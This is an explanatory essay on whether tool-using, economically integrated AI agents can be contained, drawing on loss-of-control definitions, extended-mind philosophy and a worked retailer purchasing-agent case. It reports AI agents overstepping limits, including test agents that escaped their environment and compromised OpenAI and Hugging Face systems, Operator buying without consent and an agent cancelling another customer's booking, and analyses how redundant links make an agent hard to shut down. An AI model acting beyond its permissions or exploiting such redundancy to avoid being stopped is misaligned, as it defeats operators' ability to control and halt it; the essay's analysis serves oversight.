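# How Tool Use and Economic Integration Affect Whether AI Systems Can Be Contained

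## What containment, loss of control and economic integration mean

In AI research, containment means keeping a system's effects within limits set by its operators. For a long time, people who wrote about it asked whether a hypothetical, very intelligent machine that was shut off from the world could get out. The systems that companies run today are connected from the start. They send email, browse the web, run code, place orders and ask people to do things. Their operators need to know whether they could still keep such a system within limits or remove it, and what they would lose by doing so.

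Most of these systems are AI agents. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), a group of 40 experts that the United Nations General Assembly established, defines an agent in its *Preliminary Report* as a computer system that can plan and act autonomously towards goals with the tools at its disposal. In slightly more mechanical terms, an AI agent is an AI model that someone has set up to take a series of actions towards a goal, using tools, with limited human direction. A tool is any software function the model can call: a browser, an email account, a code runner, a payment service. The model itself only produces output such as text. A program around it picks out any request for a tool, runs the tool, and feeds the result back to the model as new input, and the cycle repeats until the task is finished or somebody interrupts it. (So "the agent sent an email" is shorthand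 for a model writing a request and quite ordinary software sending the message.)

For the user, an AI agent differs from a chatbot mainly because it can work while they are away. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told Anadolu for *As AI agents act in unexpected ways, is ‘rogue AI’ really here?* that the user can take a shower or go to sleep while the agent keeps working.

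### From isolation to ordinary use

Early containment proposals assumed isolation. The philosopher David Chalmers, in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010), suggested building the first very advanced AI systems inside simulated worlds and studying them there before allowing them any contact with the real world. He doubted that the isolation could be perfect, because observing such a system already lets information out. Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, in *Thinking Inside the Box* (2012), considered a less isolated system, an "oracle" that acts on the world only by answering questions. They thought it might be safer than an unrestricted system but still potentially dangerous. The novelist and computer scientist Vernor Vinge had been more pessimistic in 1993. He argued that a mind that thought a million times faster than its keepers would eventually come up with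 helpful advice that would incidentally set it free.

Connection to outside services became the normal condition for AI systems, although even the doubters had mostly assumed that isolation would be the starting position and that someone would have to decide to end it. In March 2023 OpenAI began to let its chatbot ChatGPT use plugins, which are connections to outside services, including a web browser, a code runner and the sites of travel and grocery companies. The models of the day were far weaker than the machines in the thought experiments, and being able to look things up makes a chatbot more useful. Isolation became something that operators arrange for special purposes such as testing.

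By 2026, ordinary businesses were using AI agents. The Hindustan Times cites reports that several US banks are restricting what their own agents can access and reviewing how to stop an agent that exceeds its authority. In June 2026, the Reserve Bank of India published draft guidance under which regulated firms would classify their models partly by how autonomous the models are and what actions they can take.

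Figures for the spread of AI in general are easy to find. According to the UN panel's report of July 2026, over a billion people use conversational AI every week. Five months earlier, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) had given a figure of at least 700 million for the leading systems in the *International AI Safety Report*, a synthesis of research by more than 100 experts. The two counts may not cover the same products, so the difference between them is not a growth rate. Bengio, Clare and colleagues also report that the share of US workers using general-purpose AI, which can do a wide variety of tasks, rose from 30% in December 2024 to 46% by mid-2025. On another measure, evidently a narrower one, US use ranged from 18% in the information sector to 1.4% in construction and agriculture.

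These four figures are of limited use for measuring economic integration because they count both a person who asks a chatbot for a recipe and a buyer who leaves an agent to pay invoices overnight as users. Only the buyer has given an AI system an economic role.

### What ties an agent into the economy

Tools, internet access, money and people are the main ties between an AI system and the outside world. Tools turn a model's output into actions. Internet access lets the system reach other people's computer systems and also exposes it to text written by strangers. Money is the most general of the four, since an agent with a budget can buy whatever someone will sell. The people are human helpers, meaning anyone who acts for an AI system, whether as an employee, a hired worker, a persuaded stranger or a user who has grown attached to it. A helper can do physical work, sign documents and provide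 a legal identity. The legal identity is important because renting computing power can require an identity check. Such a check is a minor nuisance for most adults, but Bengio and colleagues note that the models of their time could not reliably pass one.

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at Apollo Research, an organisation that evaluates AI models, call a resource or opportunity available to an agent an affordance, and the authorisation to use it a permission. A company email account is an affordance, and a rule that the agent may write to suppliers but not to customers is a permission. Affordances are usually broader than permissions, because it is simpler to hand over a whole account than selected parts of one. Anadolu describes a small case that arose from this gap. An Australian man reportedly asked an agent to get him into a crowded Pilates class, and the agent booked further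 ahead than the gym allowed and cancelled another customer's reservation. The man had authorised a booking, but the gym's system made the agent's other actions possible too.

Economic integration is the degree to which an AI system buys, sells, holds accounts, directs people and does work that others depend on. This definition covers both the system's spending power and other people's dependence on it, and a system can have one without the other. A trading program with a large account and no customers could buy a great deal, but hardly anyone would notice its absence. A hospital scheduling system may have no budget, but removing it during a working day would be very disruptive. Spending power mainly affects how far a system's effects can reach, while dependence mainly affects whether anyone will be willing to switch it off.

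In an invented case that has both, a retailer runs a purchasing agent that takes 2,000 actions a day, most of them small, such as opening a price list, reading a supplier's reply or correcting a stock record. The agent spends 200,000 dollars a week (10.4 million a year). It works through email and suppliers' websites, and it writes notes on suppliers, prices and past disputes in its own memory store to read later. At its request, two employees telephone suppliers who don't answer email, inspect damaged pallets and sign documents.

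An AI system that takes 2,000 ordinary actions a day acts about once every 43 seconds around the clock. A manager who spent one minute checking each action would need more than 33 hours to review a single day's work.

### Three questions about containability

Suppose the purchasing agent's effects have stayed within the retailer's limits for a year. In that sense, the retailer has contained it. Containability is the extent to which operators could still contain a system if something went wrong, meaning how far they can identify what it consists of, limit what it affects, and stop it without unacceptable losses. The year is only weak evidence of containability, because nothing may have happened to test it.

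**Can the operators say what the system is?** An operator who draws the system's boundary in the wrong place will limit or remove the wrong thing. The model is part of the purchasing agent, and so presumably is the program that runs its tools. It is less clear whether the memory store is. If the retailer replaced the model and kept the notes, the new model would read them and might well favour and avoid the same suppliers and repeat the same mistakes. Stix and colleagues adopt a definition of an AI system that includes the model, databases from which it retrieves information, and certain kinds of prompt. Philosophers who hold the thesis of extended cognition go further and argue that things outside a brain or a model can be parts of a cognitive system, not merely aids to it. On a generous reading, that might even include the two employees.

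**Can they limit what it affects?** A spending cap is easy to set, but a large order within the cap could still lead a supplier to hire ten people and leave other retailers without stock. Bengio and colleagues list three relevant features of a system's surroundings. Criticality is the importance of whatever the system touches, such as a power grid or a payment network. Access is the set of channels through which it can affect the world, and permissions are its authorisations to take particular actions. They compare an agent that can use cloud computing infrastructure, and so could create new computing resources, with a customer service chatbot that has no such opportunity, although both could use the same model.

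**Can they stop it, and would they accept the consequences?** The retailer can easily stop the system by revoking its passwords. Withdrawal means taking a deployed system out of use, either wholly or by cutting its tools and connections. Here it would leave open orders that nobody has read and two employees who no longer receive instructions. If the retailer still has buyers who know the suppliers, it faces a bad week. If it let them go two years ago, the disruption would be much more serious, and the manager deciding whether to shut the system down knows that.

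An AI system can be easy to limit but disruptive to remove, or the reverse. A translation program on a hospital's own server, with no internet connection, has clear boundaries and limited reach, but removing it could still be disruptive once the staff rely on it. A hobbyist's agent with a credit card and access to the open web is easy to switch off but hard to limit while it runs. Saying only that a system "can" or "cannot" be contained therefore gives an assessor little information.

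### What counts as losing control

Containment failures can be minor, brief and inexpensive. Loss of control is supposed to mean something worse, but there is no agreement on how much worse. Stix and colleagues reviewed existing definitions and found that they differ on how capable the system has to be, whether control or only oversight is lost, and whether the loss can be reversed. They also looked at how older industries use the term, but this didn't settle its meaning. In aviation it can mean that an aircraft has left its intended flight path, in the car industry it can mean a skid, and in cybersecurity it can mean unauthorised access to personal data.

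Bengio and colleagues define loss of control narrowly: one or more general-purpose AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control, and regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible. Both conditions must hold, so an agent that has escaped its developer's control doesn't qualify if the company whose servers it runs on can easily shut it down. They explicitly distinguish these scenarios from current cases of AI systems behaving in unintended ways. Loss of control would require three factors: capabilities sufficient to undermine human control, a propensity to use them that way, and a deployment environment that offers the opportunity. Economic integration is part of the deployment environment.

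This propensity is usually called misalignment, which means that a system pursues aims, or uses means, that its developers and users did not intend. The UN panel, quoted in the Common Dreams article *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'*, explains how misalignment differs from ordinary error: better competence often reduces mistakes that come from ignorance or bad luck, but better planning can strengthen a misaligned system's unwanted behaviour.

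Experts disagree about how likely loss of control is. Bengio and colleagues report that some find it implausible, while others think outcomes as bad as human extinction are possible. In February 2026, they judged that AI systems at the time showed early signs of the relevant capabilities, but at levels too low to cause loss of control. That judgement predates the incidents of the following summer and has aged less well than the definition of loss of control.

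Stix and colleagues prefer degrees. They place scenarios along two axes. Severity is how many people an event affects and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to interrupt the harm once it is under way. Out of this come three categories:

- **Deviation** covers events that cause some harm or inconvenience and are relatively easy to contain. The upper limit is the level of economic damage at which the US government's Strategic National Risk Assessment begins to treat something as a national event.
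- **Bounded loss of control** covers great damage or suffering that people can contain with difficulty, perhaps at great cost.
- **Strict loss of control** is maximally severe and permanent, as with human extinction.

This is useful to an official who has to decide whom to call, but the evidence behind it is thinner than the diagram suggests. The authors plotted twelve scenarios from the literature on arbitrary scales from 0 to 100. They used economic impact as a proxy for both severity and persistence, so it is hard to tell from the plot how far the two vary independently. They also acknowledge that the boundaries are not exact. Bengio and colleagues' "extremely costly or impossible" seems to cover the upper part of the bounded category and all of the strict one.

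Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, have a more basic complaint, which is that people who write about losing control rarely say what control is. Their answer is that control is the ability to set plausibly attainable goals, ones that are not a foregone conclusion, and reliably achieve them. A farmer with a splendid harvest who can't cook stays hungry, and mastery over the field does not help him. To be in control, on this account, a person or group must

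- be able to set goals and change them,
- have a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening,
- have enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in the way (engineers call this requisite variety), and
- keep the goals of the parts reasonably in line with the goals of the whole.

Any of these can fail without an AI system gaining anything. For example, the retailer might want to drop a supplier but find that it can't, because the reasons for every past decision sit in the agent's memory store in a form that no manager can follow. The retailer has then lost some control over its purchasing, even though the agent has seized nothing and may be doing its job perfectly. Chin and colleagues add that control always depends on whose control is meant and at what level, so a firm can lose control of one department and keep control of the business. The drawback is that this sense of losing control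 is broad. Chin and colleagues say such losses have been possible for a long time and need nothing close to superintelligence, and a company that cannot leave its accounting software would seem to have suffered one.

The UN panel's September 2026 press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026*, gives a fourth definition, under which control is lost when people cannot "reliably direct, constrain or stop" an AI system that acts autonomously. Yoshua Bengio, who led the *International AI Safety Report*, also co-chairs the panel, but the panel's definition has no condition about how hard it is to regain control.

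One event shows how much depends on these choices. According to the panel's summary of its brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, AI agents in cybersecurity training and tests at OpenAI went beyond their test environment between May and July 2026 and compromised parts of the systems of OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. No human directed the individual steps, but people eventually stopped the activity.

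Under Bengio and colleagues' definition this is not loss of control, because the companies regained control and could evidently bear what it took to do so. In Stix and colleagues' scheme it is most likely a deviation, unless the damage turns out to be far larger than the companies have disclosed. Chin and colleagues' account has to be applied to each party separately. Hugging Face wanted to keep intruders out of its production systems and failed for about two and a half days. OpenAI wanted a closed test and did not have one, and it was also late to detect the problem. The Hindustan Times dates the compromise of Hugging Face to 11–13 July and OpenAI's detection of suspicious internal activity to 19 July. Humanity at large continued to set and achieve its goals much as before.

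The panel's wording is the most awkward to apply. The panel describes the event as a warning about one possible route to loss of control, yet agents that exceeded their limits for weeks seem to meet its description of agents that nobody could reliably constrain. Perhaps the word "reliably" explains the difference. The panel stresses that halting these agents doesn't guarantee that people could halt more capable ones. That point concerns what operators can count on, which a single success doesn't establish.

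These definitions help explain some of the public disagreement about the summer. The Hindustan Times reports that Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, said at a conference in November 2026 that "significant loss of control events" were already happening, and that OpenAI had lost a big chunk of its own computing infrastructure to the agents. Thickstun told Anadolu that the scenario in which AI outgrows human control does not seem to have happened, and he suspects the companies of hyping their products. They could both be right about what happened, because Russell means particular machines on particular days, while Thickstun means the whole relationship between people and AI.

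The definitions also produce very different incident counts. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British organisation that tracks reported incidents, counted 11.3 loss-of-control incidents a day in the 30 days to 7 August 2026. Based on the public evidence, the count for the same period would be zero under Bengio and colleagues' definition.

The high bar also excludes forms of loss of control that matter for economic integration. Bengio and colleagues cover only active loss of control, in which AI systems undermine oversight. They leave out passive loss of control, in which people rely on AI so widely for decisions and other important functions that human control erodes without any system resisting it. Stix and colleagues also leave out gradual human disempowerment, because they consider it so uncertain. Yet over-reliance is the most direct result that integration could have, and of the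 three research accounts, only Chin and colleagues' can accommodate it.

There is a good reason to reserve "loss of control" for the demanding sense and to call other senses "passive" or "weaker". Integration almost automatically raises the risk of losing control in the everyday sense, since an agent with more tools has more ways to break a rule. But it may not raise the risk in the demanding sense, because an agent with accounts, contracts and employees leaves a trail in other people's records, which might make it easier to catch.

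## Deciding where a deployed system begins and ends

The retailer can't easily say whether the memory store and the two employees are parts of its purchasing agent. Philosophers of mind have argued for nearly three decades about the similar question of whether things outside the brain can be parts of a person's thinking. Their arguments yield some tests that an operator can apply. A system with parts in many places isn't necessarily hard to contain, even if these arguments make it seem so.

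### Otto's notebook

*The Extended Mind* (Clark and Chalmers, 1998) gave the thesis of extended cognition its standard form. Clark and Chalmers begin with people fitting shapes into gaps on a screen, as in the computer game Tetris. A player can rotate a shape mentally, which takes about 1,000 milliseconds, or press a button to rotate it on the screen, which takes about 300, including the time to choose the button. David Kirsh and Paul Maglio, the psychologists who measured these times, found that players often press the button to find out whether a shape will fit. Clark and Chalmers then imagine an implant that rotates the shape inside the player's head. They argue that if the implant's work would count as thinking, it is arbitrary to exclude the button merely because it is outside the skull.

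The general rule behind this is the parity principle. Under this principle, a part of the world counts as part of someone's thinking if it does a job that we would unhesitatingly count as thinking if it happened in their head. The principle applies to things people do to work something out, so it excludes actions like pouring cement into a hole in a dam, which changes the world but isn't thinking.

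Clark and Chalmers imagine a man named Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes what he learns in a notebook he carries everywhere. When he hears of an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, he looks up the address in his notebook, finds that the museum is on 53rd Street, and walks there. Inga, whose memory is sound, hears of the same exhibition, remembers the address, and walks there too. Presumably Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street even before she recalled it. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto also believed it before he opened the notebook, because the written address does for him what a stored memory does for her.

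Many notebooks would not qualify, but Otto's meets three conditions: it is constantly available and he rarely acts without consulting it when it might be relevant, he can easily get at the information, and he trusts it automatically. Clark and Chalmers mention a fourth condition, that he consciously accepted the information at some earlier time, but they consider it debatable. They also treat qualifying as a matter of degree. The internet would probably fail for most people, while certain files on a person's own computer might pass. Another person might also pass within a narrow area, such as a waiter who remembers what a regular customer likes to eat.

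A variation on the same story, about a man called Twin Otto, is useful for thinking about AI systems. Twin Otto is physically identical to Otto from the skin inwards, but he once wrote down 51st Street by mistake, so he walks there. Someone who examined only the two men's brains could not explain why they ended up in different places.

### Being coupled and being a part

The philosophers Frederick Adams and Kenneth Aizawa object that a thing can be closely coupled to a process without being part of it. A sailor adjusts to the wind from second to second, but the wind isn't part of the sailor. In *The Ethics of the Extended Mind*, Clowes, Smart and Heersmink describe this contrast as one between causal and constitutive claims. Embedded cognition, the rival to the extended mind view, grants that notebooks and phones greatly influence thinking but holds that the thinking itself happens inside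 the head.

The philosopher Schneider (2024), in *From LLMs to the Global Brain*, summarises the critics' view that the notebook would need richer integration to be part of Otto's mind. Information from the notebook reaches Otto through his eyes, like anything else he reads, and doesn't flow around his brain the way the brain's own signals do. Critics can add that a healthy person who leaves a laptop at home still thinks perfectly well. Clark and Chalmers had anticipated some of this with the example of Lucy, whose biological memory is poorly connected to the rest of her brain. Remembering takes her longer, but she still believes what she remembers, so a slow connection doesn't by itself disqualify the notebook.

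Clark later offered a more persuasive case in reply to a different critic, Jerry Fodor. As Schneider recounts it, brain damage has left a woman called Diva unable to do division, and a silicon chip in her brain restores the ability. When she divides, the chip and her neurons work together. If the chip counts as part of her thinking, then non-biological things can be parts of a mind when they connect to it in the right way. The chip's location also seems not to matter, since it could sit outside her body and communicate by radio.

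Diva's case counts against the view that only brain tissue can think. It gives less support to Otto's case, because it includes the very integration that critics found missing from his notebook. Schneider takes a similar position. She accepts Diva's case, thinks well-integrated implants would be fairly clear cases of extended cognition, and doubts that ordinary laptop use is one. She describes this doubt as a feeling and does not try to settle the debate.

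An operator also doesn't have to settle whether an agent's notes are part of its thinking or only a cause of it, because deleting them could change which suppliers get orders in either case. The philosophical conditions are still useful, because something a system always consults, reaches easily and accepts without checking is likely to strongly influence what the system does, while something that is only on the same network may have no influence.

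### When the core is a model

Clark and Chalmers wrote about human minds, and most of the work that brings AI into the debate keeps a person at the centre. In *AI Extenders*, Hernández-Orallo and Vold (2019) focus mainly on software that extends its user. They define a cognitive extender as an external physical or virtual element that is coupled to enable or improve cognition, and whose whole benefit is lost when the element is gone. Users can lose more than that benefit if their own skill has declined in the meantime. In one passage, they grant that the definition could also cover AI systems that draw on objects, other AI systems or people, but they don't develop the idea.

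Smart makes the full reversal in *Human-Extended Machine Cognition*, arguing that the physical machinery behind a machine's cognition may sometimes include human beings. He sets three conditions: we would accept the process as cognitive, people and technology carry it out together, and the technology does most of the controlling and coordinating. For the first condition, he adapts the parity principle by having us imagine the machine's process going on in a human head and ask whether we would then call it cognitive.

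Smart's main example is a program by Steve Branson and colleagues that identified birds in photographs. Few people can name an indigo bunting, but almost anyone can see whether a bird has a blue belly or a conical beak, and such features were difficult for the machine vision of the time. The program therefore chose the most informative question, put it to human volunteers, combined their answers with its own analysis of the picture, and asked another if necessary. It used no volunteers for easy photographs and depended on them completely for the hardest. Smart counts the volunteers as parts of the system because the program determined whether to question them, what to ask, and when.

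Smart's third condition, that the program is in control, is important because without it the same people and software could equally be described as humans extended by a computer. In an office, it may be unclear whether the condition is met. The purchasing agent in the retailer's case sends two employees on errands, but a manager sets its budget and can cancel the errands, so the agent and the manager each do some of the directing.

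The agent's memory store is a much more straightforward case. If the surrounding program adds the relevant notes to the model's input before every purchasing decision, and the model's output follows them without any check, the store meets the conditions of constant availability, easy access and automatic trust at least as well as Otto's notebook, which he can't read everywhere. It even partly meets the debatable fourth condition, since the notes came from the agent's own earlier work.

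Two deployed agents can differ in the same way as Otto and Twin Otto. Suppose two retailers rent the same model, and one agent's saved notes say that a certain supplier delivers late. That agent avoids the supplier, while the other keeps ordering from it. Someone who tested the model without either set of notes would miss this difference, and could approve a system that behaves quite differently from the one in use.

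Clark and Chalmers see some force in the objection that real thinking belongs to the portable package a person takes everywhere, and that the rest is an add-on. That picture fits people better than AI agents. Otto can still walk, talk and decide to go to a museum without his notebook. But a model without its program and tools produces output that nobody acts on, and without stored notes it starts each new job with no record of the last one. The model may be the most expensive part of the purchasing agent, but it can't make purchases on its own.

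Some tools work something out, and others change something. Searching old invoices would count as remembering if a buyer did it in her head. Moving money wouldn't count as thinking wherever it happened, so a payment service, probably the tool an operator worries about most, isn't a candidate for extended cognition.

These authors' criteria differ on whether other models and people count as part of the system. For Hernández-Orallo and Vold, an extender differs from a collaborator in lacking autonomy. They also exclude cases where someone hands over a whole task, such as giving a program an entire novel to translate. A small model that reads one scanned invoice at a time would fit their description of an extender, but a second agent with a week-long assignment and its own budget would be a collaborator, as would nearly any employee. In Smart's account, an employee can be part of the system,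 provided that the machine does the coordinating.

For containment, it seems better not to count people as components of the system. Smart's argument is strongest for an imagined person who exactly matches a piece of software in speed and output. Real employees can refuse to sign a document or tell a manager that a request looked odd. An operator who thinks of them as components may overlook some of the most useful checks available.

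Where the system's boundary is drawn also affects who is to blame. Clowes and colleagues describe Janet, a recruitment consultant whose AI system turns out to discriminate between candidates. The developer looks responsible if the system is merely a tool, but the decisions are Janet's if it has become part of her mind. Reversing the thesis, so that a person becomes part of the AI system, has the uncomfortable implication that an employee who signs a bad contract at an agent's request was only part of the system. A court would be unlikely to accept that argument, so a retailer should not rely on it.

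### The network identification problem

So far the operator has known what is connected to what, and the only doubt has been over what to count. Schneider thinks that people will often lack even that knowledge. She is concerned with very large networks of AI services, devices and users, and she expects it to be difficult to tell where the network that a person has joined begins and ends. She calls this the network identification problem, and it builds up as follows:

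1. A single application can serve several AI networks, and each of them does something different with the data it receives.
2. The application is then a part of every one of those networks, so the networks overlap.
3. Companies, concealed actors or AI agents may belong to a network without announcing it, and one of its key parts may therefore be unknown to the people who study it.
4. Ordinary users, and specialists as well, will therefore struggle to say where the network ends. A user may not even know how many networks she belongs to.

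The purchasing agent illustrates each step on a small scale. Its email provider may run AI services that process the agent's messages for other purposes. A supplier's website may feed the retailer's orders to a pricing program, which raises the price of whatever the agent buys regularly. The supplier may rent that program from a company the retailer has never heard of. When the agent pays more the next month, the cause is partly software that no diagram of the agent includes.

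Overlap alone wouldn't make a network impossible to map. Two bus routes can share a road, and passengers can still look up where each one goes. The argument depends mostly on the third step, which Schneider supports mainly by argument. Some of the systems she has in mind are secret government ones, whose existence she infers from the data's obvious value to intelligence services. That inference is plausible, but it doesn't establish how often an ordinary company's agent would have an important part that the company couldn't find.

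Some of the difficulty also comes from how Schneider defines membership. A node is anything that supplies sensory input or computes a function for the larger system, so a fixed camera on a beach qualifies. People qualify when information flows both ways between them and the system, as it does on social media. She does not require them to be cases of extended cognition, so a person can belong to a network that isn't part of that person's mind. With a definition this broad, almost any boundary will look arbitrary. A stricter definition would set a minimum for how strongly a part must interact with the rest. Schneider notes that measures of such integration exist, but she doesn't apply one for reasons of space.

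Her problem is harder for some parties than for others. The retailer can list the accounts it has opened, the programs it runs and the permissions it has granted, and with decent records it can see most of what the agent does through them. An outsider has a much harder time, for a reason Clowes and colleagues give when discussing privacy. An employee of a cloud company who wants to respect customers' extended minds has to know which files are part of one. Those files look like any others, so the employee would have to watch how a customer uses them, which is the intrusion the employee was trying to avoid. A hosting company that wanted to find every part of a misbehaving agent would face the same obstacle, since a file of supplier notes looks the same whether an agent or a human buyer reads it.

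Schneider also argues that interacting AI services could form larger systems that no single organisation controls. The problem of identifying where a system begins and ends doesn't depend on that claim, and it could arise even with a perfectly obedient agent.

### Whether an extended system is harder to contain

Having parts outside the model makes a system hard to contain only if the operator can't reach those parts. Often they are much easier to reach than the parts inside, just as Otto's notebook is easier to take away than the memories in Inga's brain. Clowes and colleagues point out that if Otto moved his notes to an online store, companies, hackers and government bodies could follow his thoughts remotely. That would be a serious loss of privacy for Otto, but similar access is convenient for the operator of an AI agent, who can read a memory store written in ordinary language and delete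 a bad entry. She can't do that with the billions of numbers that make up the model.

A system with very few outside parts can also be hard to contain. A program that runs on any ordinary computer, needs no account or payment, and is easy to copy has hardly any extended cognition. Yet withdrawing every copy could be much harder than stopping an elaborate agent that depends on a single bank account.

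An engineer might object that this discussion is unnecessary because people can stop a machine without a theory of where it ends. They only need to know one link that the machine can't work without, and cut it. People switch off computers without deciding whether the keyboard is part of the computer, and they find out which link matters by testing.

For many deployed systems this is right. The purchasing agent's model runs on a developer's servers, its tools run through the retailer's program, and either company can stop the orders in minutes. But the engineer's method needs a link that is both necessary and controlled by someone willing to cut it. A link is not necessary if the system can substitute another for it. If the agent can reach suppliers by email or through their websites, an operator who closes one route may believe that the agent has stopped when it has only switched to the other.

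Substitution is normal in extended systems. Smart, drawing on Clark's later work, argues that a capable thinker recruits "whatever mix of problem-solving resources will yield an acceptable result" with the least effort. A person who has mislaid her calculator uses pencil and paper. The bird program used volunteers for hard photographs but not for easy ones, so its parts changed from one picture to the next. Removing the volunteers would have ruined many of the answers, but the program would have kept running.

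Strictly, the condition doesn't have to concern a single part. Reliability engineers use the term "cut set" for any group of parts whose joint removal stops a system. Suppose that the purchasing agent can place orders as long as it has

- the model, and
- the program that runs its tools, and
- the payment account, and
- at least one of email, the suppliers' websites and an employee with a telephone.

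Removing any one of the first three stops the orders, as does removing all three routes in the last line together. An operator can therefore cope with substitutes if one party controls a whole cut set and knows what is in it. Stopping the orders becomes difficult when every cut set includes something the operator has overlooked or that belongs to someone else.

This also narrows the network identification problem, because a hidden part can obstruct a shutdown only if it can replace something the operator removes. A part that only receives data, such as the supplier's pricing program, can't keep the agent running after the retailer cuts off the agent's model. It still matters for limiting the agent's effects, since it may retain information it has already received.

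### Three boundaries for one purchasing agent

The retailer can draw its agent's boundary in three ways, by asking which parts would pass the parity conditions, which parts the agent stops working without (meaning that it places no more orders), or which parts the retailer can revoke. Suppose the retailer rents the model from a developer, and the agent calls a second, smaller model to read scanned invoices. Suppose also that suppliers accept orders by any of the three routes and want payment with the order.

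| Part | Passes the parity conditions? | Do orders stop without it? | Can the retailer revoke it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main model | Yes, as the core | Yes | Its own access only |
| Program that runs the tools | Yes, with the core | Yes | Yes |
| Memory store | Yes | No | Yes |
| Invoice-reading model | Yes | No | Its own access only |
| Payment account | No | Yes | Yes |
| Email account | No | No | Yes |
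| Suppliers' websites | No | No | Its own logins only |
| Two employees | For damaged pallets, perhaps | No | It can end the errands |
| Orders already accepted | No | No | Not without the supplier |

Some entries need a word of explanation. Email and the websites fail the parity conditions because the agent compares the offers that arrive through them and doesn't simply believe them. The employees are a borderline case of the kind that Clark and Chalmers allowed for with the waiter. The agent always asks them about damaged pallets and always accepts the answer, but it manages nearly everything else without them. (On Hernández-Orallo and Vold's criterion they would be collaborators even there.)

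The memory store shows why the parity list is useful. The agent would keep ordering without the store, though less well, but keeping the store could pass an old model's mistakes on to a new one. So the parity list is a good guide for someone who wants to understand the agent's behavior, correct it or test it properly. It is a poor guide for switching the agent off quickly, because it omits the payment account, whose removal would stop the agent, and includes two items whose removal would not.

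To switch the system off, the retailer needs to act on a component that appears on both the second and third lists. In this setup, the main model, the program and the payment account are on both, so the retailer can halt the orders by cutting off any one of them. The retailer can revoke only its own access to the model, not that of the developer's other customers, but this is enough to stop its orders.

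The third list is a guide to what a shutdown leaves behind. Orders that suppliers have accepted remain binding unless the suppliers agree to cancel them, and the agent's old messages stay in the suppliers' inboxes. A retailer that revoked everything it could would still have to deal with these orders and messages by hand.

The overlap can shrink without anyone intending to make the agent harder to stop. Suppose the suppliers begin to offer 30 days' credit. The agent can then place orders without the payment account, so a manager who froze the account could still find that the retailer had run up a debt. At 200,000 dollars a week, the debt would reach about 857,000 dollars by the time the first bill fell due. Either cutting off the model or shutting down the program would still be enough to stop the agent. Next, the retailer arranges for the program to switch to another developer's model whenever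 the first is unavailable, which is a sensible precaution against breakdowns. Now only shutting down the program would work. If a contractor then keeps a standby copy of the program on its own servers, no single action will stop the agent.

The retailer could still stop the agent at that stage by revoking access to both models, as long as it holds both accounts and somebody remembers the second one. But if the contractor has its own model access and its own supplier accounts, the retailer can't stop the agent by itself and has to call the contractor.

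## Tracing what tools and internet access let a system affect

An operator who knows what an AI agent consists of, and whom to call to stop it, still has to find out what the agent can affect while it runs. Stix and colleagues examine a system's surroundings rather than starting with its abilities, working from the general setting down to single authorisations. They do this because researchers haven't agreed on which abilities would let an AI system escape control, which smaller skills make up those abilities, or how strong the abilities would have to be. A retailer, for example, can list the accounts it has given its purchasing agent even though nobody has set a threshold for the agent's abilities.

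### Deployment context, affordances and permissions

A system's deployment context is what it is for and where it runs. An army might use one AI system to transcribe archive documents and another to help select targets. Both run in a military environment, but only the targeting system is in what Stix and colleagues call a high-stakes context, where a malfunction would probably do severe damage and events are so complex and fast that a fault can spread before anyone has time to intervene.

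The assessor therefore asks whether the context is high-stakes and how a failure could spread through connected systems, including ordinary software. Stix and colleagues suggest critical infrastructure, the military and AI research itself as a first list of high-stakes environments, and they would rule out some uses entirely, such as direct control of nuclear weapons. The list is based on limited material, since infrastructure and the military are each included largely because of two published scenarios. The general principle of judging a system by its context is more useful than the list. A purchasing agent for a clothing chain works in an ordinary context, but the same agent with the same tools would work in a much more serious one if it ordered blood-thinning drugs for hospitals.

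The assessor next examines each affordance, asking whether the task requires it, what actions it makes possible, what harm those actions could do, and whether a more capable future system could persuade a poorly informed user to grant more affordances. Listing the possible actions takes the most work. The retailer gave the purchasing agent an email account for writing to suppliers, but the agent could also use it to write to competitors and journalists, or to register with any online service that requires only an email address.

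The assessor then narrows each remaining affordance by setting permissions. The basic rule is least privilege, a long-standing principle in computer security under which a user or program gets only the access its task requires. For example, an agent that follows the news on a social media site needs permission to read posts but not to publish them. The assessor also weighs how much oversight people give up with each permission. Someone who lets an agent run any code on a machine may no longer know what the agent is doing there.

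The word "permission" can mean a rule or a barrier. Stix and colleagues mention a case in which OpenAI's agent Operator made a purchase when a user had asked it only to find the cheapest option. OpenAI had trained Operator to ask for consent before buying anything, but nothing outside the model stopped it. The retailer could likewise write "contact suppliers only" into its agent's instructions, or it could set its mail server to reject every address that isn't on the supplier list. When tracing what the agent can affect, an assessor should assume that only the mail server's setting will stop it from emailing anyone else.

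Stix and colleagues recommend repeating the exercise at set intervals and whenever the risk changes. They doubt this will be enough in the long run, because tight limits make a system less useful and operators will want to loosen them. Loosening them could eventually produce what the researchers call a "state of vulnerability".

### Effects that go beyond the permission

A list of permissions understates what an agent can affect when the agent can write to something that other people read or other programs run. Suppose the purchasing agent is allowed to update one shared price file. The tills in 60 shops load that file every night, and the program that restocks the shops uses it to decide which goods are selling at a profit. One wrong entry then changes what customers pay in every shop and what lorries deliver the following week, although nobody authorised the agent to control either.

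How far an error spreads depends on how many people or programs read it and what share of them act on it without checking. If an error has *k* readers, a share *p* of them act on it unchecked, and each of those passes it on to *k* new readers, then each step multiplies the number acting on the error by *kp*, on average. With three readers, of whom 20% act unchecked, *kp* is 0.6, and the expected total over all steps is 0.6 + 0.36 + 0.216 + …, or 1.5. If half of the readers act unchecked, *kp* is 1.5, and the expected total passes seven after three steps and keeps growing until there are no new readers left.

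These totals are only rough, because real readers overlap and share habits. Still, whether an error dies out or spreads can depend entirely on the readers, even if the agent's permission stays the same. An assessor therefore has to ask who uses what the agent writes and whether they check it.

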